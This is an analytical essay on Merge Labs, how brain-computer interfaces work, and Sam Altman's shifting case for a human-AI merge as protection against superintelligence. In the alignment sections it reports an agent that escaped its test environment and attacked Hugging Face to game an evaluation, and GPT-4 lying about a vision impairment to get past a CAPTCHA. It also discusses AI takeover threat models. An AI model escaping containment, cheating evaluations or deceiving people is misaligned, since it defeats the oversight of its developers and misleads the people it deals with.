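# Merge Labs and the entry of AI company leaders into brain-computer interfaces

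## Brain-computer interfaces, merging with AI, and alignment

Merge Labs, a San Francisco Bay Area company, is developing brain-computer interfaces. It came out of semi-secrecy in January 2026 with $252 million from investors. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is one of its six co-founders. OpenAI also invested, and *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI* (Bowden, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's investment was the largest.

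Merge Labs takes its name from "the merge", a phrase people in Silicon Valley use loosely for the joining of humans and AI. It can mean habitually consulting a phone, wearing a headset that types what the wearer is thinking, or ending any difference between a person and a machine. Altman has written about a merge since 2017. Understanding what he means by it, and whether it has anything to do with keeping AI safe, requires some knowledge of what brain-computer interfaces can do.

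### What a brain-computer interface does

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into signals for a computer. Some BCIs also let a computer change brain activity. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), found no agreed definition and left out systems that stimulate the brain. Merge Labs' founders talk about both recording and changing brain activity, so the wider definition suits them better.

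A man whom researchers call T15 is paralysed and barely able to articulate speech because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed four small grids of 64 electrodes each in his motor cortex, the brain region that controls movement. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) follows him for nearly two years after the surgery.

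To move a cursor, T15 imagines moving his right hand. The hand stays still, but neurons in his motor cortex fire anyway, in a pattern that varies with the movement he imagines. The electrodes pick up the voltage spikes of individual neurons and slower voltage changes in the surrounding tissue, and wires through his skin carry these signals to computers on a cart. Software there divides the signals into short slices of time and converts each slice into a list of numbers. A decoder, which is a neural network trained on T15's own signals, turns the numbers into cursor movement. Another decoder detects the pattern that goes with squeezing the hand and turns it into a mouse click. Because brain signals shift over time, T15 begins the day with a short calibration in which he imagines moving towards targets on the screen and the software relearns which pattern goes with which direction.

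His electrodes sit in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech, not the hand, yet the cursor worked about as well as cursors that other teams had controlled using signals from the hand area.

When T15 tries to talk, a separate decoder uses the speech signals to estimate every 80 milliseconds which sound he is attempting. A language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. He has communicated this way for more than 3,800 hours at home with no researcher present, averaging 56 words per minute, and has kept a full-time job. He rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct, though only 53% were entirely right without a correction.

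This set-up recognises hand or mouth movements that T15 attempts or imagines, but it does not read thoughts in the everyday sense. Some of the fluency comes from the language model's statistics about what people tend to say.

Recording brain activity is called reading, and changing it is called writing. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) lists medical uses of writing, including implants that stimulate the cortex in response to signs of an epileptic seizure, deep-brain stimulators that adjust themselves to the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and electrodes that give the user of a robotic arm a sensation of touch. These devices alter a rhythm or produce a sensation, which is far less than installing a skill. Jiang gives the example of playing the piano, where copying a pattern of activity from one pianist's cortex into another person's would work only if the pattern also fitted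 the recipient's hands, muscles, senses and past practice. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or concepts.

BCIs also differ in how they reach the brain. Invasive devices need surgery and range from sensors just under the skull to electrodes inside brain tissue. Non-invasive devices stay outside the body, usually in a cap or headband. A sensor that rests on the dura, the membrane around the brain, therefore counts as invasive even though it does not touch neurons.

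The trade-off between the two has shaped the field. Implants give faster and more precise control, according to GAO, because they measure stronger signals at the source. The best signals come from electrodes pressed against neurons. However, deeper implants risk more damage, and scar tissue can weaken the signal over the years, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, an account of the Merge Labs launch based on a meeting with every founder except Altman. Most implants also cover only one small area. Trials have therefore recruited people with severe disabilities, who have the most to gain. As of December 2024, US regulators had not authorised any implanted BCI for sale. China has since become the first country to do so, for people with partial spinal cord injuries, according to Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant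 for commercial use*.

### Bandwidth

Merge Labs' case depends on bandwidth, the amount of information that passes between brain and computer per second. OpenAI wrote in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that the company's interfaces would work "at much higher bandwidth". Mikhail Shapiro, the co-founder whose Caltech laboratory developed much of the early technology, told Core Memory that the interfaces would reach many more neurons than existing devices do.

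Those two claims are not quite the same, and Jiang's paper helps explain the difference. An interface's raw capacity is how many neurons it can record or stimulate, and how finely. Software can then distinguish some number of brain states in the raw signal. The amount a person can deliberately express or take in per second may be far smaller. T15's 256 electrodes produce a lot of data, yet in a standard test he conveyed 2.9 bits per second with a cursor, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. He conveys more through speech, at 56 words per minute, which is 5 or 6 bits per second by the common rough estimate of one bit per character of English.

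That is already more than half the rate an able-bodied person manages, if a survey by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister is right. They found that people process about 10 bits per second across typing, movement, perception and memory. The measure counts only what changes the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist hits, but not how hard. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes thousands of fine adjustments with fingers and eyes, but the measure counts only the choice of each turn, which happens a few times a second. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through a Neuralink implant with an enormous number of channels might be about as fast as a phone call.

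*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an objection to the figure by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. They accept a limit of this kind for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, where they think most of the brain's information flows. The objection is fair against a claim about the whole nervous system, but it offers less help to someone who wants to tell a computer what to do, because that is a deliberate act.

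Jiang concedes a more serious gap, which is that every estimate so far comes from people acting through their bodies with ordinary tools. The brain might form plans or meanings much faster than hands and mouths can express them, but nobody has measured this. Speeding up healthy people by orders of magnitude would depend on it being true. Jiang doubts that it is, because brains evolved to control bodies at the speed bodies can move, and expects large early gains that then taper off.

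T15 gained enormously because his illness had taken away his ordinary ways of communicating. There is little evidence that an interface would greatly increase the output of someone who can already talk and type. Recording from more neurons could still make an interface more accurate and less tiring, and recovering even a slow signal from noisy tissue can take a great deal of raw data. The eye already sends the brain about ten million bits per second, so input is limited less by the screen than by how little of that information a person can attend to.

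### Three meanings of merging

In its weakest sense, merging with AI means relying on software. People use phones to keep track of their appointments and feeds to select their news, and after a while they would struggle without them. In his 2017 essay, Altman counts this as the beginning of the merge. It requires no BCI, and by this definition more than a billion AI users have begun to merge.

In a stronger sense, merging means having a direct brain link that a person uses as a tool. T15 has such a link. His intentions reach the computer without passing through his muscles, but he decides what to say and can correct a sentence that comes out wrong. Naomi Bashkansky, a researcher, left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, which trains models to turn non-invasive brain recordings into text. She expects healthy people to want a direct link too. In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky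 (2026) predicts that AIs will become "a natural, joyful extension of you".

In a joint system, human and machine thought would mix so thoroughly that nobody, including the person, could tell them apart. No existing device comes near this. It would presumably need fine-grained writing as well as reading, across much of the brain. Yet much simpler devices are sometimes described in the same terms. *The Merge*, Vance's magazine profile of the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, describes the merge as the moment when "human intelligence and artificial intelligence, become one", although the implant is used to move a cursor.

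The distinction between a tool and a joint system can become unclear well before anyone reaches full fusion, as one of Bashkansky's sketches of the near future illustrates. In it, a worker wearing a headband looks at some charts and is vaguely confused by the labels. Conduit's model converts the confusion into a written request to relabel them, drawing partly on its statistics about what this person might say, and automatically sends it to an AI agent. Later, the worker briefly thinks about a lunch appointment while making coffee, and the agent starts preparing material for it. Jiang argues that a decoded brain state becomes a person's expression only once the person has selected, recognised and authorised it, because a word can be active in the brain while it is still one of several candidates. Automatic sending removes that step, so the worker may be unable to say which instructions were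 theirs, even if they are delighted with the results.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the best-known earlier forecast of a merger. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that progress would then accelerate until humans and computers essentially merged around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The "singularity" is the point at which machine intelligence overtakes people and the future becomes impossible to predict. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that Kurzweil was joining Subsense, which is developing a BCI that uses inhaled nanoparticles instead of surgery.

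### Alignment and the question of the merge

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, including over the long term, and is separate from making them capable. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, got onto the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an internal evaluation. Its developers wanted to measure its abilities, but the agent pursued the score instead. Alignment matters more for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work, because people could no longer count on noticing or stopping such behaviour.

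A BCI changes how a person communicates their wishes to a machine. Alignment also concerns what the machine does with those wishes, so a better channel does not by itself make an AI behave better. Anyone who argues that merging makes AI safe has to explain how the better channel would lead to better behavior.

There is some evidence that the merge is being offered as a way to make AI safe, as a product, and as a goal in itself. Altman's 2017 essay made a safety argument, presenting a merge as humanity's best chance of avoiding a conflict with superhuman AI. OpenAI's announcement of its investment instead describes BCIs as "a natural, human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI" and looks forward to useful products. It does not discuss alignment, and it uses the word "safe" only to describe the device. Alex Blania, another co-founder, told Core Memory that such a device was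 "equally important as AGI itself", referring to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He said the device would make the technology meaningful to people and widen their experience of the world. His reasoning is closer to treating the merge as a goal in itself, worth reaching whether or not it makes anyone safer.

One person can hold all three views, but they have different implications for timing. Blania expects the research to take many years, and Kurzweil forecasts human-level AI some sixteen years before the merger. Someone who sees the merge as protection against superintelligence has a reason to want superintelligence delayed until the merge is possible, whereas selling an interface gives no such reason.

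## Altman's case for a merge, 2017 to 2024

Before he recommended a merge, Altman wrote about the dangers of AI. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he published two blog posts on what he called superhuman machine intelligence. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he described it as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He argued that a machine would not have to be evil to kill everyone. More probably, it would be indifferent to people and wipe them out in pursuit of some other goal, because most goals could make use of resources that people are using. He compared this to the way people kill bacteria when they wash their hands, without bearing them any ill will.

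Altman proposed regulation as the remedy in *Machine intelligence, part 2*. He wanted governments to watch for groups building such a system, and companies to show regulators periodically what their systems could do. Past a certain point, developers might have to work only on computers with no network connection, get human approval for each round of self-improvement and submit parts of their code to outside review. The first superhuman system would have to run under a rule against harming humanity. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement any of this. He mentioned the merge only in the last of his five proposals, as the most optimistic version of a future shared with such machines, and added that "we don't have to figure this out today."

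Over the next two years the merge became much more prominent in what Altman said. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) recalls a 2016 New Yorker interview in which Altman predicted conflict between people and AI and called uploading brains to the cloud the "full-on-crazy version" of a merge. In September 2016 Altman interviewed Elon Musk for Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. In the transcript, *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016), Musk proposed a faster link between the brain's cortex and people's digital devices. Musk thought that if anyone who wanted the link could have it, nobody would need to fear a dictator AI, because people would collectively be the AI.

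Six months later, at an event in London, Altman made a similar case himself. He suggested that if humans and AIs both wanted to be the dominant species in the universe, each would try to enslave the other. MIT Technology Review's *The AI mind merge vision that Silicon Valley won’t give up* quotes him calling this "a recipe for conflict every time".

### The argument of "The Merge"

Altman set the argument out in full in December 2017, in a short essay called *The Merge*. (Vance's later profile of a Neuralink patient has the same title.) Most people in Silicon Valley, he writes, guess that humans and machines will merge some time between 2025 and 2075. His reasons for wanting this to happen run roughly as follows:

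1. Unless people destroy themselves first, they will build AI that is smarter than they are.
2. If two species both want to be dominant, and only one can be, they will come into conflict.
3. A single team whose members all care about each other's well-being would avoid that conflict.
4. So a merge is "probably our best-case scenario".

Altman's conclusion follows only if AI will want to be dominant and merging would produce a team whose members care about one another, and he assumes both without argument.

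Altman calls a merge the best case and names one alternative, in which humans could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then die out. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and is then no longer needed. Musk has made the same comparison, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Elon Musk’s*, and also calls a merge the best case. Some critics think Altman's merge would itself amount to human extinction. Altman does not discuss a third possibility, an AI that remains separate from people and treats them well, although alignment researchers are trying to build roughly that.

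In the essay, Altman describes the merge as gradual and already under way. He writes that phones tell people what to do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. He calls this co-evolution, in which AI changes people and people then improve the AI.

Altman is unhappy with how the merge has gone so far. He writes that no single person understands the algorithms any more, and that they optimize for their creators' goals in ways no human could work out. He found the algorithms very hard to resist, and was becoming "extremely addicted to the internet" until he made a real effort to stop. In a footnote he predicts that the hacking of people's attention will be his generation's version of the sugar epidemic. He says he is angry and unhappy more often than he used to be, and less often turns those feelings into anything productive.

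Altman ends the essay by urging the whole world to take the matter more seriously. He writes that the merge needs worldwide coordination, which is slow. He does not say who should coordinate or what they should agree on, so the appeal is less specific than his five proposals of 2015.

### Is superhuman AI inevitable?

Altman bases his first premise on a general rule that scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics allow them. The rule doesn't specify when they will happen, but his argument depends on timing, because a merge can prevent a conflict with superhuman AI only if it comes before the conflict. Altman also expects brain interfaces and genetic enhancement to arrive, but he gives no reason to think they will arrive first.

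If anything, Altman's evidence suggests that superintelligence would come before the merge. He expects things to move quickly because computing hardware and the number of clever people working on AI are both improving or growing exponentially. Those are reasons to expect fast progress in AI, but they are little help in predicting how quickly surgeons and neuroscientists will learn to connect it to a brain. If "merge" includes using a phone, then the merge did come first, but it is hard to see how owning a phone would protect anyone from a superintelligence.

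Believing that AI is inevitable can also be a reason to build it. In a May 2015 email to Musk, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman suggested that if AI was "going to happen anyway", it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He also promised to support regulation aggressively. Altman may have been right that Google would have gone ahead without him. But when several groups reason this way, each speeds up AI development because it believes it can't stop it.

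The premise is easier to defend as a claim about the long run. Altman writes that co-evolution "probably cannot be stopped" but also asks for worldwide coordination, which makes sense if he thinks people can influence how superhuman AI arrives but not whether it does. That view is compatible with delaying its arrival and with most of what he proposed in 2015.

### Would an AI want to dominate?

In 2015, Altman worried about an AI that was indifferent to humans. His 2017 essay instead describes a rival AI that wants what humans want, and he does not explain why he moved from one danger to the other.

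The 2015 posts do offer a way to connect them. Altman expected that someone would probably give a program the goal "survive and reproduce" one day, and that even if nobody did, both would be useful steps towards many other goals. An AI might therefore seek control over computers, money or energy without wanting dominance for its own sake, because these would help with whatever it was trying to do, and people would be in its way.

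There is some evidence for this version. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, outside researchers told the model to gain power and become hard to shut down. When it was blocked by a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites, it asked a freelance worker for help. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, and it claimed to have a vision impairment. The Atlantic's *Does Sam Altman Know What He’s Creating?* (2023) reports that the model had written in its reasoning that it should not reveal it was a robot. The researchers had supplied the goal of gaining power, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-4 wanted power, but it does show that the model chose deception, unprompted, as a means to an end. The agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 is a clearer example, because nobody had asked it to seek power.

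So Altman's second premise still holds if "wants to be dominant" is replaced with "has goals that conflict with people's". This change weakens the case for merging, though. Merging could, at least in principle, end a conflict between two rivals by making them one party. But an indifferent AI is dangerous because it makes decisions without regard for people's well-being, and it could be just as indifferent to a person whose brain it was connected to.

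Hudson, a software developer, raised a related objection in a blog post the day the essay appeared, writing that Altman's merge "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". People can decide to build a link to an AI, but a superhuman AI would also have to keep using it, and the AI might do better alone if the human is slow and often wrong.

### Does joining two parties give them the same aims?

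If the merge began with phones and feeds, Altman's own experience suggests that its first stage did not bring people's aims closer to what the software was optimising for. He wanted to concentrate, but the feeds optimised for whatever their creators had chosen. Using them more led him to chase likes and did not make the algorithms optimise for his attention span.

Altman could reply that this was a bad merge. He writes that people need to work out what a "successful merge" looks like, so he evidently thinks a merge can fail. But he describes a successful merge as one in which the members of the team care about each other. People can live safely alongside an AI that cares about them without merging with it. Altman has not explained how merging would make an AI care about people if it did not already, so somebody has to do the alignment work with or without a merge.

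Musk offered Altman a better argument in the 2016 interview, which was that AI could become a third layer of the mind, alongside the limbic system, which he associates with instincts, and the cortex, which does the thinking. He said those two occasionally conflict but mostly work well together, and that he had never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either.

The comparison shows that systems with different aims can coexist in one brain, but it is less clear that an AI could join them as easily. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in the same body and die with it, whereas an AI in a data centre can keep running after the person it was connected to dies. Perhaps engineers could create a similar dependence by building an AI that could not function without its human partner. Neither Musk nor Altman suggests this, and it would get harder as AI became more capable, because developers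 would be giving up more by keeping the human involved.

Even a perfect bond between one person and one AI would create billions of pairs, rather than the single team that Altman describes. In June 2015 he had written to Musk that OpenAI's mission would be to use general AI for "individual empowerment", because a future in which many people held the technology seemed the safest. That may guard against one company or dictator controlling everything, but it does nothing to stop the pairs from fighting each other. The human and the AI in a pair might also agree completely on causing harm. In his second 2015 post, Altman expected the first serious dangers to come from humans and machines working together, and gave the example of people deliberately using AI to wreak havoc on financial markets or air traffic control.

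### Electrodes or a chatbot

Altman writes that people could merge by plugging electrodes into their brains, or by becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". In London he had already listed electrodes, uploading brains to a computer, and everyone having "their own little chatbot that becomes an extension of their world" as ways to merge. MIT Technology Review noted that he cared less than Musk about which system people used, as long as it was "not us versus AI".

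Hudson thought the definition was far too broad. He argued that a laser measures a gap more accurately than a tape but is still just a tool, and that if using tools counts, the merge has already started in crows. Torres makes a similar point with the stone tools of *Homo habilis* and with pacemakers, and sets the threshold at technology that would turn people into a different kind of being.

Hudson's test is whether technology makes progress with no human in the loop. In 2017 he suggested watching for AI that discovers new materials, software that speeds itself up, and machines that design their own manufacturing methods. These are good signs that AI is becoming powerful, but it is strange to treat them as signs of a merge, because a machine that makes discoveries without people depends on them less and so is, in one sense, less joined to them.

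If friendship with a chatbot is enough to count as a merge, nobody needs surgery, and Altman's argument does not support brain implants. Friendship even fits his third premise better than electrodes do, since friends are supposed to care about each other and there is no obvious reason why an electrode would make anybody care about anything. But a chatbot may not be capable of that kind of friendship. Torres argues that companies design companion chatbots to flatter their users, which would make them a more intimate version of the feeds that Altman complained about.

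If only electrodes or uploading count as a merge, Altman's argument must also assume that a closer physical connection brings closer aims. Musk preferred a brain link because he thought people communicate with their devices too slowly. Altman agreed in the interview that humans are slow, but his argument in "The Merge" does not depend on speed. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* also doubts that befriending a chatbot is a true merge, and concludes that Altman must mean people becoming digital. His wording does not require this, because a team can have members of different kinds. He may not have decided what he meant.

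Altman's personal choices are a little more revealing. Mukherjee (2018), in *Brainstorm Health Daily*, listed him among about two dozen reported customers of Nectome, a Y Combinator start-up that proposed to embalm people's brains for $10,000. The procedure would kill the customer, so Nectome aimed it at the terminally ill. "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," Altman said. Five years later he told The Atlantic that he did not judge people who wanted a relationship with an AI, but did not want one himself. He had reportedly signed up for the most extreme form of merging and turned down the mildest, neither of which involves a brain-computer interface.

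### A device that reads inner speech

By 2023 Altman was describing something closer to a product. On Joe Rogan's podcast that October, he said an external device might someday read a person's internal monologue. *Sam Altman* (Jeans, 2023) reports that he imagined words appearing in the user's field of vision in response. He called this "the pong", presumably after the early video game, and thought even such a crude first version would be very valuable.

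It would also be very difficult. Even T15's implant decodes only speech that he is physically trying to produce. Altman wanted to pick up words that a person is only thinking, from outside the skull, where the signals are weaker. The idea had some basis, since Jeans mentions that researchers had just used AI to decode speech from non-invasive recordings. But in the remarks Jeans quotes, Altman does not say how his device would work.

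The reasons Altman gave had changed too. He still thought AI was "definitely inevitable", and in the opening of the interview, transcribed in The Joe Rogan Experience's *OpenAI CEO on Artificial Intelligence Changing Society*, he still spoke of humans co-evolving with technology. But he called the thought-reading device a "tool", and the reported remarks about it do not mention a struggle between species. He told Rogan that people were already some way down this path, because anyone who loses their phone is at a disadvantage to everybody else. This argument is about keeping up with other people, and it would apply just as well if AI posed no danger.

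When discussing safety that year, Altman focused on governments. He told The Atlantic that he saw no "long-term happy path" for humanity without something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee AI, which is close to what he had wanted in 2015. He also recalled fearing, as a younger man, that AI would surpass people, colonise the universe and leave them behind in the solar system, an idea he now called "so naive". He still worried about AI, and had recently signed a statement calling it an extinction risk. But the dangers he described to the magazine were engineered pathogens and hacked nuclear weapons, and a merge would not obviously protect against either.

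Altman was already looking for a new BCI months before his remark on Rogan's podcast. Ashlee Vance, the journalist who covered the Merge Labs launch for Core Memory in January 2026, wrote that Altman had been telling him about a "secret chase" for a new external BCI for at least three years, or since about the beginning of 2023 or earlier. Around September 2024, Vance put Altman in touch with Sumner Norman, a co-founder of Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that was building ultrasound-based brain interfaces.

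## Brain interfaces in "The Gentle Singularity", June 2025

On 10 June 2025 Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his blog about the arrival of superintelligence. He begins by writing that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. "Takeoff" is the moment AI begins to improve itself, as Kahn (2025) explains in *Past the event horizon?*, and the word "gentle" seems to put Altman among those who expect it to be slow, or at least fairly slow.

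Altman wrote that researchers were using AI to do AI research faster. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but distinguished it from AI rewriting its own code. He saw other feedback loops starting too. Money from AI was paying for more data centres, and robots might eventually build the robots, chip factories and data centres needed for the next round of AI. Even so, he thought living through these changes would feel "impressive but manageable". He expected that people would still love their families and swim in lakes, and would soon take each new wonder for granted.

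His reason is that progress follows one smooth exponential curve, which looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back. That fairly describes how exponential curves look, but it doesn't address whether people can keep up with the progress. Altman raises the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a month. At that rate, the four years between two US presidential elections would contain 480 years of research at the old pace, which could leave a government too far behind to catch up even if the curve were smooth.

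### "Plug in" and "the merge happens slowly"

Altman writes that it is hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, and suggests that discoveries might follow one another quickly. People might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next, or go within a year from a breakthrough in materials science to "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces". He expects that many people would live much as before, but that "at least some people will probably decide to 'plug in'".

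Altman introduces both examples with "maybe" and uses them to convey the speed of progress rather than to date any particular invention, so the forecast is weaker than it looks. The word "true" suggests he did not think existing devices qualified. Jackson (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s*, took him to mean an implant that superintelligence would make possible. The part about superintelligence fits the essay well, but Altman does not mention surgery, and less than two years earlier he had described an external device to Joe Rogan.

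A year would be remarkably quick. A better electrode material might well help, but researchers would still have to implant the new electrodes in people and wait to see whether they lasted. In a December 2026 interview, Altman acknowledged part of this difficulty, saying that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up biology when experiments are slow and data is limited (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

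Altman forecast that 2026 would probably bring systems able to "figure out novel insights", and it did. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model produced new results on ten open mathematics problems. *Hurtling through 2026* counts more than a dozen open questions that AI agents settled with machine-checked proofs or counterexamples. But these results are little evidence of how soon a brain interface will follow, because mathematics, unlike a brain interface, doesn't require testing on patients.

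A few sentences after mentioning brain interfaces, Altman writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly." He does not explain "merge" or use the word elsewhere in the essay, so a reader who had missed his 2017 essay would have to guess what it means. He may mean reliance on software, which was already well under way. If he means a direct brain link, "slowly" seems inconsistent with a device that might appear within a year of a breakthrough, though perhaps he means that the device could arrive suddenly and people would adopt it gradually.

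Altman had also called the merge gradual in "The Merge", where he used this to explain why people had stopped talking about a "singularity", a word that suggests a single moment. There he treated the gradualness as a reason to worry, writing that gradual processes are hard to notice and warning that double exponential functions "get away from you fast." In 2025 he used the word "singularity" again, but called it "gentle" and presented its gradualness as reassuring.

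Altman does not mention in the essay that he had been looking for a new brain interface for at least two years. The first reports of Merge Labs appeared two months after the essay.

### Alignment, then distribution

Near the end of the essay, Altman turns to safety and suggests that the best path "might be something like" this:

1. Solve the alignment problem.
2. Make superintelligence "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

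Altman defines alignment as a robust guarantee that AI systems will "learn and act towards what we collectively really want over the long-term". An AI that did whatever its user told it would fall short of this definition whenever the user wanted something that would harm others or that the user would later regret. Good behaviour in most tests would also fall well short of a guarantee.

Altman supports distribution because he has confidence in society, which he calls resilient, creative and quick to adapt. He expects people to make plenty of mistakes and some things to "go really wrong", but he also expects people to learn. He wants users to have a lot of freedom within broad bounds that society decides on, and wants the world to start discussing those bounds soon.

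Altman clearly puts alignment before the wide distribution of superintelligence, but it is less clear that he puts it before building superintelligence, and Jackson was unsure whether he meant to. Five months later, in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI was firmer and ruled out deploying superintelligent systems that nobody can robustly align and control, though a company could still build such systems without deploying them. OpenAI comes closer to a rule about development in *Our principles*, where it expects periods when it and others must make sure they have "sufficiently solved" serious alignment problems before going further.

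Neither step includes the merge. Altman does not suggest that brain interfaces would help anyone work out what people really want, or that they would stop superintelligence from becoming concentrated. He mentions them earlier in the essay, alongside space colonisation, as something that rapid AI progress might produce. Eight years earlier, he had regarded the merge as something very close to humanity's main protection against AI. Someone who still held that view would be expected to mention the merge in a safety plan.

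### From necessity to choice

The two essays differ on nearly every point about the merge:

| | "The Merge" (2017) | "The Gentle Singularity" (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason to merge | Two species that both want dominance will fight | Some people will want to |
| Who merges | Everyone, as one team | "At least some people" |
| The alternative | Humans may fade out after building their successors | Life goes on in much the same way |
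| How good it is | "Probably our best-case scenario" | One possible wonder among several |
| What Altman asks for | Worldwide coordination | Alignment, wide access and a public conversation about bounds |

The most important change is in who merges. A merge could hardly prevent a conflict between humans and AI if most humans stayed out. Leaving the decision to individuals makes sense only if those who decline will be safe anyway, so something else must have made the AI safe, which in the 2025 essay is alignment.

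It is less clear how free the choice would be. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a commentary on the essay, Mowshowitz (2025) compares refusing to plug in with refusing to own a phone or a computer when those devices can also compete for your job. Altman made a milder version of this comparison when he spoke to Rogan about losing a phone. But Mowshowitz adds that the pressure to plug in might be weak, because if AI does every job better by itself, people lose little by staying unplugged, and an employer who wants a human might insist on one without an interface.

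Altman's view of affection between people and machines seems to have changed too. In 2017 he thought a close friendship with a chatbot could count as a merge. In 2025 he writes that people have a lasting advantage over AI because they are "hard-wired to care about other people", whereas "we don't care very much about machines". He means this to reassure anyone worried about work, since people will keep wanting things from each other. But if he is right, the human side of the mutual care that the 2017 team needed is missing.

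Altman never says that he has abandoned the earlier argument. He may now see alignment as more promising, or he may have left out the conflict between species because he was writing for a wider public as the head of a company with hundreds of millions of users. His reported remarks about a thought-reading device in 2023 had already omitted it. He still writes of "the merge" as something that is happening, and "plug in" echoes the electrodes of his 2017 essay.

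### What happened to the social media feeds

Altman describes the same harm from social media feeds in both essays. In 2017 he cited the feeds as a sign that the merge had already started, and in 2025 he used them as his example of misaligned AI. He writes that their algorithms are incredibly good at keeping people scrolling, but do so by "exploiting something in your brain that overrides your long-term preference".

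Together, the essays imply that the merge began with misaligned AI, so merging cannot be what aligns an AI. Altman could avoid this conclusion by saying that feeds were never part of the merge. But he would then need a narrower definition than the one he gave in 2017, and he could no longer say that the merge had begun years ago.

Social media feeds weaken one possible argument for brain interfaces, that AI would serve people better if a direct link let it learn more about them. Altman writes that the feeds "clearly understand your short-term preferences", and they use that understanding to keep people scrolling. A brain interface might reveal long-term preferences as well, but a company that earned its money from attention would still have a reason to ignore them, and it would know in much more detail what it could exploit.

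The example has limits as an account of alignment. Mowshowitz points out that the feeds are aligned with the companies that run them. He argues that everyone knows how to make a feed serve its users better and why the companies don't. He also quotes an exchange between the forecaster Eli Lifland and the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Lifland was less worried about an AI with short-term goals than about being unable to give a superintelligence any chosen goal. Ladish replied that Altman had the right target, because anyone able to align an AI with a long-term goal must have solved the general problem too. Lifland still thought the example gave the wrong impression.

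Lifland has the stronger argument. Ladish is right about the definition, but the feeds worked roughly as their makers intended, and the makers chose the wrong goal. The agent that attacked Hugging Face is an example of the other kind of failure, because nobody at OpenAI wanted it to attack. Someone who learned about alignment only from Altman's example might conclude that companies just need better intentions.

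Mowshowitz imagines a feed that serves each user's true preferences so well that people spend too much time on it and too little making friends. It would be aligned with every user but might not meet Altman's definition, which depends on what people collectively want. A brain interface that carried out one person's wishes perfectly could have the same problem.

### Mowshowitz on the plan for safety

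Mowshowitz thanks Altman for publishing the essay, then criticizes most of it. His simplest complaint is that the plan for solving alignment is to solve alignment. Altman does not propose a method, discuss how hard the problem might be, or say what should happen if nobody solves it. A year later, in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called alignment a hard research problem and said that OpenAI's researchers would need AI systems to work on it alongside them. That is at least a method, although it depends on being able to trust the AI that helps with the research.

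By November 2026 Altman no longer thought that solving alignment would be enough. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how much smarter than people superintelligence can become (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They wrote that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman proposed no such limit in the 2025 essay, where he wrote only that "we are about to find out" how far AI could go beyond human intelligence.

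Mowshowitz also calls the plan contradictory. He asks how each user can be free to use AI as they like if every AI acts towards what humanity collectively wants. The text offers a reply, because Altman wants users to have freedom within bounds that society sets. Laws work in much the same way, and few people think they contradict freedom. This leads to Mowshowitz's next question, which is who decides on the bounds. Altman says that the world should start that conversation, but he does not start it himself. He was still asking the question in September 2026. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes him on the meaning of alignment: "aligned to whose values? What if different parts of humanity disagree?"

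Mowshowitz disputes Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything. He argues that nobody adapts to being decapitated, or to competing with something sufficiently more capable than they are. Altman, however, makes the claim while discussing lost jobs, and when he relies on society's resilience later in the essay, he has already assumed that alignment is solved. An aligned superintelligence would presumably not kill people, but it could still outcompete them at everything, and Altman does not explain how a society would keep control of its affairs once its most capable members were machines.

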